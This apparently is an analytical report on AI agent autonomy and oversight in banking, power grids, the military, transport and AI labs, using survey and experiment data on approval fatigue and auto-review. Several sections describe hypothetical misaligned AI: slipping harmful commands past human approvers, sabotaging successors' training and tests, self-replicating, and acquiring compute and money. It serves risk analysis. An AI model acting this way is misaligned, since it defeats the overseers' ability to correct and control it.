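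No public dataset measures the privileges that agents hold inside banks, utilities or governments. Existing accounts, such as the vendor's description of the agents at the California grid operator, each cover a single system. A useful dataset would list the credentials each agent can reach, the operations they permit, and how many of those operations the agent has used. It would also have to record what agents do with general-purpose tools, which a list of permissions doesn't show. Publishing this data would help attackers, so regulators might have to collect it confidentially and release only totals.

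Stein's monitoring was part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities, and Stein suggests that the authorities could also track the share of transactions that agents carry out. Banks would have to supply that figure. A search of public code found 1,578 servers with payment tools, but it can't show whether any bank has connected one to its own payment system.

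## How much AI agents do without human approval

A bank that connects an agent to its payment system also has to decide whether a person will approve each payment. If an employee checks every payment, a misaligned agent has to get a harmful one past the employee, but without those checks it can use the same login to send harmful payments repeatedly.

### Autonomy, capability and access

*Autonomy* is how much an agent does before a person intervenes. Capability is what the agent could do if people left it alone, and access is what it can reach. Stein attributes autonomy to how people configure a system, whereas the system's tools determine which actions are possible. Siri, for example, asks for the user's input at most steps, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can take many steps from one instruction. A user can also give Claude Code more autonomy by changing its settings so that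 it stops asking for permission. This change doesn't make it more capable or connect it to anything new.

Each of the three needs its own measure, because a measure of one can miss a change in another. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contrasts data on real use with a capability test by METR, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent success rate on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In real use, only about one stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. The gap is smaller than it looks, because METR counts the time a person would need and Anthropic counts the time the agent ran. For example, an agent that took 40 minutes to finish a job that would take a person five hours would fit both figures.

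Researchers can also estimate autonomy without watching an agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs the agent, which is cheaper and safer than a live test. But such a score would measure what the code allows, so it wouldn't capture differences in how closely users supervise the same program.

### How long agents work alone

Anthropic drew on two sources, Claude Code and its public API. It can follow whole Claude Code sessions, but nearly all of them involve programming. The API, through which other companies build agents on Claude, covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic sees only single tool calls there and can't reliably link them into sessions.

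Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, where a turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, then became somewhat shorter as many new users joined. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks it partly reflects users' growing trust, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

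Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and so appears less autonomous. Counting actions avoids this problem. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 and found that each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. A user might ask for a faster database and leave Claude to choose the commands. The study excluded sessions without human participation, which are a substantial share of activity, so it probably understates how much agents do alone.

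Autonomy is highest inside AI companies. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026). On one day in June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock, which is more than one person can review command by command.

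Use outside OpenAI was much lighter, and about two thirds of users never ran two agents at once during the week studied. But in a sample of individual users, the share who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent about five months later, according to a model's estimates.

### A million actions

Anthropic also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API and had Claude rate each one. About 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in 73 percent of the calls, and 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

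These figures are reassuring about the typical action, but they are less reliable than the large sample suggests. When Anthropic checked Claude's ratings, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes saw involvement where there was none, so the 73 percent figure for human involvement is an upper bound. The data also come from a single provider, which can't see whether a customer reviews the agent's work later, or whether a risky action is real or part of a test.

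Even 0.8 percent is about 8,000 actions in the sample. Rating calls one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Reading a file that contains a password changes nothing, so it would probably be rated harmless, but the password could give a misaligned agent further access. Humans were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, but in 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

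### Watching instead of approving

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong rather than approving each action.

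Interrupting an agent when something seems wrong is a sensible way to catch ordinary mistakes, but it may not catch misalignment. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 percent) or because it was slow or doing too much (17 percent). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found a similar pattern. About 65 percent stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34 percent did so because it was about to run a risky command. A misaligned agent that did its assigned work well while also pursuing something else would give its user little reason to interrupt.

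Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic considers this an important kind of oversight, but a misaligned agent could choose not to ask. About 12 percent of Claude's stops were requests for missing passwords, tokens or other access, so users regularly decide whether to widen an agent's access, often while busy with something else.

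### What people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses the prompts. About half of active command-line users had also written rules that approve some commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any command that starts with "python", which is broader than it looks because a Python script can do almost anything.

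An approval rate of 97 percent is consistent with careful review. If only one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. Anthropic points out that the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer another design.

Other studies give better reasons to think that approval is often a habit. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 percent of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent did so. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, approved without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types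 of action. The sample was not representative and the developers answered from memory, but they had little reason to make themselves look worse.

Users let agents act without careful review partly because approval prompts are frequent and often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Prompts also tend to show a command but not its effects. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script allows whatever code the script contains. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so permission systems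 shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

### A test with planted commands

The most direct evidence is an experiment Anthropic commissioned. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

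The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the check blocks harmless ones. Anthropic published the results to justify a product change. Still, the difference is probably too large for these problems to fully explain, and the decline over a session fits what other researchers have found about fatigue.

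Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because the company didn't assign users to the two modes at random.

### Automated review becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m. An engineer at the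 software company Gusto still checks each action by hand when changing live infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends doing the same for high-stakes changes.

OpenAI had introduced a similar check for Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions using the check stop for human approval about 200 times less often. In its example of 10,000 actions, 720 would previously have needed a person's approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these, and only three of the seven rejections ended with a question to the user.

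Both checks probably catch ordinary mistakes better than a tired person clicking "yes". There is much less evidence that they work against misaligned AI. Anthropic's experiment used clearly dangerous commands that the company wrote for the test. Trębacz and colleagues say that nobody should treat their check as protection against a scheming model, meaning one that strategically hides its aims.

### The limits that organisations set

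Businesses that build their own agents have often given them much less autonomy. Stein cites *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 306 practitioners. In the survey, 68 percent of the agents could take at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent could take fewer than five. These percentages are based on answers from only 60 practitioners, whose systems were already in use or in a pilot. The 68 percent therefore represents about 41 systems, many of which the researchers reached through their professional networks.

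Pan and colleagues also studied 20 deployments in detail. In 16 of them, the developers set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent helped engineers investigate faults by writing reports, but could not change the live system. Another followed a fixed series of checks for medical insurance approval. Only one agent could explore freely, and its developers confined it to an isolated test environment.

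These limits may not last. The survey dates from July to October 2025, and the teams set the limits mainly because their agents were unreliable. Agents have become much more reliable since then, which weakens that reason even if nobody has learned how to rule out misalignment. A limit on steps also restricts an agent less than it seems to, because a single step can run a long script.

### Rules that users write in advance

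If people tire of approval prompts, they might do better to decide once what to allow, before the agent starts work. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and other errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

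Participants in the first group approved each action themselves. In the second group, an AI reviewer allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Permission system | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
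|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 60% |
| AI reviewer refers some actions | 10 | 54% |
| Rules written in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The group with rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because its members had postponed most of their decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Participants then approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Every attempt to read private information was unrequested, so choosing "never" for that category would not have blocked anything they had requested, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". People in all three groups felt they had a high level of control.

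In the second group, the AI reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46 percent of them. An automated check that refers difficult cases to a person therefore depends on that person to decide them correctly.

Yan's participants had no real money or data at stake, and some of those in the rules group joined later, when recruitment was no longer random. The difference between that group and the second group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. But even the people who were asked to approve every action stopped 60 percent of the unrequested ones, far more than the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks were too different to compare the results directly, but Yan used only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language. Fewer and clearer prompts may make human approval much more useful.

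### What approval is worth on a power grid

Suppose a grid operator gives an agent a login to its dispatch system but requires an engineer to approve every command. An auditor would record that the agent can't act alone. If a misaligned agent needs four harmful commands to cause a blackout, and the engineer stops 13.6 percent of them, the chance that all four get through is

(1 − 0.136)⁴ ≈ 56%.

The chance that all four commands get through rises to about 81 percent if the engineer is as inattentive as the testers were after 50 prompts. With an automated check that stops 89 percent of such commands, the chance falls to about one in 7,000 if the check's errors are independent. If the check always misses the same kinds of command, and either all four commands are of those kinds or none are, the chance is 11 percent.

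Grid engineers know their equipment and might see only a few requests a day, so they could do far better than paid testers. But the testers saw a bare command, with no attempt by the AI to persuade them. I would therefore not use 13.6 percent as an estimate for a control room. Still, an operator that counts approval as a strong barrier should have some evidence that its staff stop harmful requests. It could test this by occasionally planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous command, as Anthropic's vendor did, and counting how many people refuse it.

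An operator should track autonomy separately from access. The ninefold increase in Claude's working time between interruptions required no new tool, password or account, so it would not have shown up in an inventory of permissions. Autonomy can also change quickly, because a supplier can change a default setting in a day, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take years to adapt to AI. Large organisations have some protection because their administrators can keep the old setting, and Anthropic initially left auto mode off by default for its enterprise customers.

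When agents act without approval, people can still find harmful actions afterwards if they keep records and read them. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20 percent of developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

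## How far critical sectors have handed work to AI

Most of the agents in these surveys write software. Power companies, banks, armed forces and transport firms use AI for other work, and they have different reasons for keeping people in charge. Companies that build AI have had fewer reasons to limit how much work they give it.

### Power and industrial control

Much of a power grid already runs without human approval. Relays disconnect a damaged line faster than an engineer could react, and power stations adjust their output automatically as demand changes. But most of this equipment follows fixed rules that engineers wrote and tested. The people who supervise the grid mostly use newer AI, which learns from data, for advice.

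The California grid operator's use of AI agents is one of the better documented cases. Khuhro reports that analysts at its western coordination centre spend about 40 hours reviewing each day's outages. One agent writes a nightly report on the outages, another answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third monitors critical outages and sends an alert when conditions change.

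An agent that only advises could still do harm by leaving something out. If a misaligned agent never mentioned that two outages were dangerous in combination, a reviewer would have to notice the omission, which is harder than spotting a bad recommendation. Khuhro describes a panel of grid specialists who recommended catching events that an AI misses by comparing its results with those of established methods and keeping people as a second check. This should catch many ordinary errors, but human review becomes less effective if reviewers come to trust the AI's report and check less themselves.

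Other control-room tools have similar roles. The US power industry's research institute offers one that answers plain-English questions about alarms (EPRI, 2026). Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents an alarm tool from a US national laboratory that runs on the operator's own computers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, describes machine learning as support for its operators' decisions. Nobody appears to publish an official count of the grids or factories that let newer AI act by itself, so the Californian figures are among the best available, even though they come from a vendor.

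Old equipment is one reason for the caution. CISA and its partners say that many industrial sites use machines without standard data formats, and that AI may respond too slowly for processes with strict timing. Operators could solve both problems by buying newer equipment.

The agencies also recommend a network design that would do more to limit a misaligned AI. The control network sends data out to the AI, which has no standing connection back in. The AI could give bad advice, but it would have to break in or persuade somebody before it could send a command.

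Security rules restrict which models a control room can use. According to slides in the US National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), the North American grid security standards currently allow no cloud service. The most capable closed models run in the cloud, so such a rule would keep them out of the systems it covers. But it may not keep them out for long, since Khuhro reports that another national laboratory has pointed to working methods for building cloud-based control-room software that complies with the standards.

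Operators might also get AI without meaning to. CISA and its partners warn that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, which may depend on an internet connection. They advise buyers to ask suppliers what the AI does, whether it can run without the supplier's cloud, and how to turn it off. An operator that didn't ask could replace a worn-out controller and unknowingly add a new route into its control network.

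### Finance

Finance has better figures, which come mainly from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms took part, and 105 of them answered detailed questions about agents.

| What firms use agents for | Share of the 105 firms |
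|---|---|
| Supporting human decisions | 80% |
| Carrying out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Acting alone, except where certain actions need approval | 22% |
| Starting and carrying out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |
| Trading, starting payments or approving customer outcomes, including plans for the next year | 9% at most |

The categories overlap, so one firm can appear in several rows. The 2 percent in the fourth row represents about two firms. The regulators present the results as evidence about the participating firms, which may not be typical of the industry.

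By contrast, an industry survey in a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, cited by CIO Dive, found that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those firms gave them autonomy. This large difference may be mostly about definitions. More than half of the UK firms with agents let them carry out some actions within rules, which could reasonably count as autonomy. How much a misaligned agent could do in such a firm would depend on the rules, which might let it file a document or move a million pounds.

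Banks and funds are more cautious about trading. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a Financial Times report. Older trading algorithms have placed orders for decades without a person approving each one, but people choose their strategies and set their limits. An AI that also chose the strategy would have much more authority.

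One reason for caution is that nobody has settled who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found open questions about liability and compensation. The committee also considered restrictions that some institutions have placed on outside agents' access to customer accounts. A bank that might have to refund a wrong payment has good reason to make an employee approve payments first. Customers can get around the access restrictions by giving an agent their password, though, and the bank may not be able to tell.

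In November the committee judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited. Its main concern about wider use is that many agents could react to the same news by moving deposits, and a bank could lose its funding before its managers or regulators had time to respond. This could happen without misalignment, with every agent doing what its owner wanted. The Bank of England is studying agents as portfolio managers in simulated markets. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank had already rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

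Firms' dependence on outside suppliers is growing faster than agents' formal authority. Third parties supplied 53 percent of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35 percent two years earlier, though differences between the two surveys limit the comparison. Three companies accounted for 79 percent of reported cloud and computing relationships. Only 24 percent of firms said they understood third-party systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on suppliers' assurances. If many banks used the same misaligned model, its copies could behave alike, and each bank would see only its own share of the activity.

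Regulators have responded mainly with guidance. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, published draft guidance in June and a final version in October. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval. The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change is sensible, since a manager who thinks of an agent as a junior colleague might expect it to have a person's common sense.

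Approval triggers depend on people responding to them well, and Anthropic's experiment with planted commands gives some reason to doubt that they will. Written policies may not help much either. In the UK survey, 94 percent of the firms had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

The low figures for trading and payments may not last. *The Mills Review*, from the FCA, describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, and predicts that consumers will soon have their own agents. Programmers can already choose from many public payment tools for agents, so the main remaining obstacle is finding a bank willing to connect them.

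### Military and nuclear command

Armed forces publish much less about their use of AI than banks do. The best-known US system, Maven, picks out possible targets in satellite images and other data and shows them to military staff. In May 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the programme, said it had more than 20,000 users. A count of users doesn't show how often they act on Maven's output or how carefully they check it first.

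The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it did not require a person to approve every strike.

The rules for nuclear weapons are stricter. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the validation of messages from commanders or the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This is a statement of policy and carries no penalties. A separate 2023 bill to ban federal spending on nuclear launches by AI without meaningful human control did not pass.

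The US and China have both endorsed human control, though in less detail. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, and that China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government's written statement after the talks included that agreement.

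If Bessent's account is right, the new agreement covers far more decisions than the one from 2024. But without a text, nobody has defined what it means for a person to be involved. An officer who approves targets is involved whether they spend 30 seconds or an hour on each. The two governments also have no agreed way to check each other's compliance, and each might suspect that the other's forces could react faster by leaving people out.

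Leaving the final decision to a human also doesn't protect against false information reaching that person. An AI with no authority to launch weapons could still make an attack appear to be under way, and a president might have only minutes to decide whether to believe it. AI is more likely to handle warning information than to control the launch itself. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI could help leaders use information faster but must never make the decision for them. Protection then depends on other sources of warning that the AI cannot alter.

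### Transport and robots

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of AI acting in the physical world without a person approving each step. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

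Waymo has an interest in the result, and the comparison depends on which human drivers are used. The number of miles is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain such a difference. But the figure measures ordinary safety and is weak evidence about rare failures that affect many cars at once. A fault in shared software can affect every car that encounters the same situation, while a tired driver's mistake usually affects only one.

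On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no crashes or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month, the company had also issued two safety recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that one had no fix yet.

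The ban shows that a regulator can take back authority from AI quickly, at least while few people depend on it. Passengers could take a slower route or call a human driver. If driverless lorries carried most of a state's food, the same order would be much harder to give. Regulators could also see the problem because the cars were on public roads. An agent that made an equally odd decision inside a company's network might go unnoticed for weeks.

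Driving software has a narrow task, and access to other systems, such as a power grid, would not obviously help with it. The greater concern is that a more general AI could take over a fleet, as in the RAND scenario of hijacked vehicles. The same is true of robots. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, including 542,000 installed that year. Most are arms that repeat a programmed movement behind a safety fence, so an AI that controlled them could damage a production line but couldn't send them to repair a power station.

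Humanoid robots are more flexible and much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025. The factories in *AI 2027* make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, about 22 times the rate at which real factories installed industrial robots of all kinds in 2024. As Lee argued in the debate with Cotra, the robots' hands and joints still aren't good enough for most of the work. This is a bigger obstacle than regulators, who are the main obstacle in driving.

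### AI developers and internal deployment

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. These companies use their own models internally, often before release, a practice called *internal deployment*. They have stronger models than the public can use, so the developer of the most capable AI is usually its first user.

This work can require unusually deep access. An agent that helps with AI research may change the company's software, run experiments on its chips, and edit the programs that train, test or monitor other models. A misaligned AI would most want to influence these systems, and its developer may give it access to them for its work. The AI wouldn't need to break into anything or wait for banks and power companies to trust it.

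Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes the risks from a highly capable AI that does some or all of a developer's research and is both misaligned and inclined to scheme. The main danger is that it could pass its misalignment on to later models. For example, it might alter training data so that the next model shared its aims, or weaken the test that would have revealed those aims. The next model could then do the same for its successor, with more ability and probably more access.

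Slow adoption elsewhere doesn't interrupt this process, because none of it happens in a bank or a power station. Suppose that a misaligned AI has a 30 percent chance of gaining dangerous access inside its developer and, separately, a 30 percent chance of gaining it through the rest of the economy. The chance that at least one of these happens is

1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 51%.

Even if caution cut every other sector's share to 3 percent, the total would be about 32 percent. Cautious sectors could also be affected later, when they bought the next model. A utility might test that model for reliability and find nothing wrong.

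Apollo Research makes a conditional argument and doesn't estimate how likely the conditions are. Its map covers only pathways in which the AI acts without human help. Apollo Research also doesn't assume that the AI can do everything perfectly or unnoticed, which makes the scenario more realistic but also gives the developer chances to stop it. Changing a successor's aims might be very difficult. Developers themselves struggle to control what their models learn, and a misaligned AI might struggle just as much while also having to hide the attempt from colleagues who know the code well.

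An AI that controlled an AI company's research cluster would have plenty of computing power, but that would not give it control of a power station or an army. It would still need one of the other routes to cause a blackout. Internal deployment matters because it could give the AI time to try those routes, along with copies of itself and better successors that could also try them.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* examines the company around the AI instead of the model alone. It defines loss of control in internal deployment as losing the reliable ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt changes that AI makes, in time to prevent serious harm. The researchers reconstructed a typical AI company from public material and applied three safety engineering methods to it. One method, STPA, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts draw a diagram of who can give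 which instructions and what information comes back, then look for instructions that could arrive too late, stop too soon or never come.

A correct decision to undo an AI's change can come too late. If 50 agents each make two changes an hour to a company's code, and staff read the logs 12 hours later, the agents will have made 1,200 changes by then. If the first was harmful, hundreds of others may depend on it. Reversing it could mean stopping work across the company, so a manager with full authority to do so may still hesitate.

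The study also found that safeguards can gradually become less independent and less well calibrated through routine work, even if nobody decides to weaken them. For example, a team in a hurry might let the agents that write code also maintain the program that checks it. Outsiders would struggle to see this, because companies' published safety frameworks don't always let them verify who is responsible for what. The researchers worked from public material, so they identified weaknesses that a company could have, some of which real companies may have fixed.

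Few laws limit how a developer uses its own models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. It doesn't require them to get permission before using a model internally. The main restraint is therefore the judgement of the developer, which may expect AI research to put it ahead of its rivals.

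### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts legal conditions on AI in critical sectors. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It also classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when it is used to detect fraud.

Companies that provide such systems must manage their risks, check the quality of their training data, and keep technical documentation. The systems must record events automatically and be accurate, robust and secure. A person must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign this oversight to people with suitable training, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties could make a misaligned AI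 easier to catch, but a company that meets them can still let AI control part of a grid.

The definition of a safety component is also narrow. The Act's introductory text gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example. An agent that only sorted outage requests might fall outside the definition, even if staff had come to follow its advice.

Most of the duties for uses like these were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July has postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety laws. The European Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply weren't ready.

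The 16-month delay can affect critical infrastructure for longer than 16 months, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A utility that installs a system in mid-2027 might therefore run it for years without having to meet these requirements, though other laws on cybersecurity and product safety would still apply.

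The Act also leaves out two of the five sectors, the military and AI research, almost entirely. It doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, and it doesn't list AI research as a high-risk use. Its rules for high-risk systems therefore do little to restrict how developers use their own models internally, although separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models cover some of the same risks.

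### Why delegation is slow, and where it isn't

Delegation to AI is slowest where AI would control a grid, trade with a bank's money or launch a nuclear weapon. It has gone much further in cars, within the limits regulators set, and furthest inside AI companies. Several obstacles to delegation overlap in most sectors, so the table gives a judgement about which matter most.

| Sector | Main obstacles | What could remove them |
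|---|---|---|
| Power and industry | Old equipment, strict timing, security rules, unreliable AI | New equipment with AI built in, approved cloud services |
| Finance | Unsettled liability, supervisors' expectations, unreliable AI | Clear rules on who pays, a good record in smaller tasks |
| Nuclear command | Stated policy, distrust of machines | A belief that a rival's forces can react faster |
| Driverless cars | Permits, public reaction to failures | More miles with few injuries |
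| General-purpose robots | Poor hands, short working lives | Better hardware and software |
| AI developers | Unreliable AI, the developer's own safeguards | More capable models, pressure from rivals |

Law is the main obstacle to handing work to AI in fewer sectors than one might expect. It matters for driverless cars, because a state can order them off the road. In the power sector, security standards restrict where software can run, but much of the advice from CISA and its partners is voluntary. Banks face many binding rules, but the FSB's recommendations on AI agents are guidance, and uncertainty about who is liable for an agent's mistakes may do more to keep people involved. Settling liability could speed up delegation, because a bank that knows the cost of a mistake can insure against it.

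Old equipment is probably the most durable obstacle to handing work to AI. Utilities keep transformers and controllers for decades, and a better model doesn't make them easier to connect. Operators are therefore less likely to give an AI access that it could misuse, but old machines may also have security flaws that it could use to break in.

AI's unreliability is a much less durable obstacle, though it affects nearly every sector. A bank that won't let an AI agent make payments because the agent sometimes confuses two accounts will have less reason to refuse once those mistakes stop. Managers can also measure reliability on ordinary work fairly easily, so they can see it improve whether or not the AI is aligned.

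## Tests of whether AI can obtain computing power and money

If no bank or utility gave an AI access to its systems, the AI would have to find its own servers and money. Researchers have tested whether current models can do this, mostly by asking a model to set up a copy of itself on another machine or by giving it a small business to run.

### The steps to independence

An independent AI would need computing power, a copy of a capable model running on it, and a way to keep that copy running while people tried to stop it. If it rented servers, it would also need an account to pay from, usually in the name of a person or company, and would have to earn more than the servers cost. It could avoid the bill by stealing computing power, but it would then have to stay hidden from the owner.

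*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes two loops in which an AI agent pays for computing power. In one, the agent earns money and spends it on computing, storage and fees. In the other, it buys servers for new copies of itself. An agent has no legal identity, so it would struggle to open an ordinary bank account and would probably rely on sellers that accept cryptocurrency, as some companies selling access to AI models and cloud servers already do.

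As with the four steps to a blackout, a model can do well at each step and still rarely complete them all. A test of one step also normally gives the model everything it needs to begin, while in practice it would have only what the earlier steps produced. For example, an agent that opened a cloud account under a false name would pass a test of opening accounts, but if the provider closed the account a month later, the agent would lose every copy running on it. The steps can also conflict, since an escaped AI that runs a business has to attract customers while avoiding attention.

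### Early replication tests

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) traces this research back to METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication", which treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench benchmark turned the problem into scorable tasks, which cover obtaining resources, copying model files out of a developer's systems, installing them on new computers, and staying there.

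Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, where the score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeded on 7 percent of its attempts would reach 50 percent. An escaped AI might not get ten attempts if a failure could expose it.

The institute, known as AISI, also reported that the five best models of the third quarter of 2025 did better at obtaining computing power and money than at copying themselves and staying in place. AISI found that several of the abilities were improving, "but only in controlled, simplified environments". According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed at replication in real conditions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, reports that models could start cloud servers and write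 self-spreading programs but had trouble with identity checks.

### A test that joined the steps

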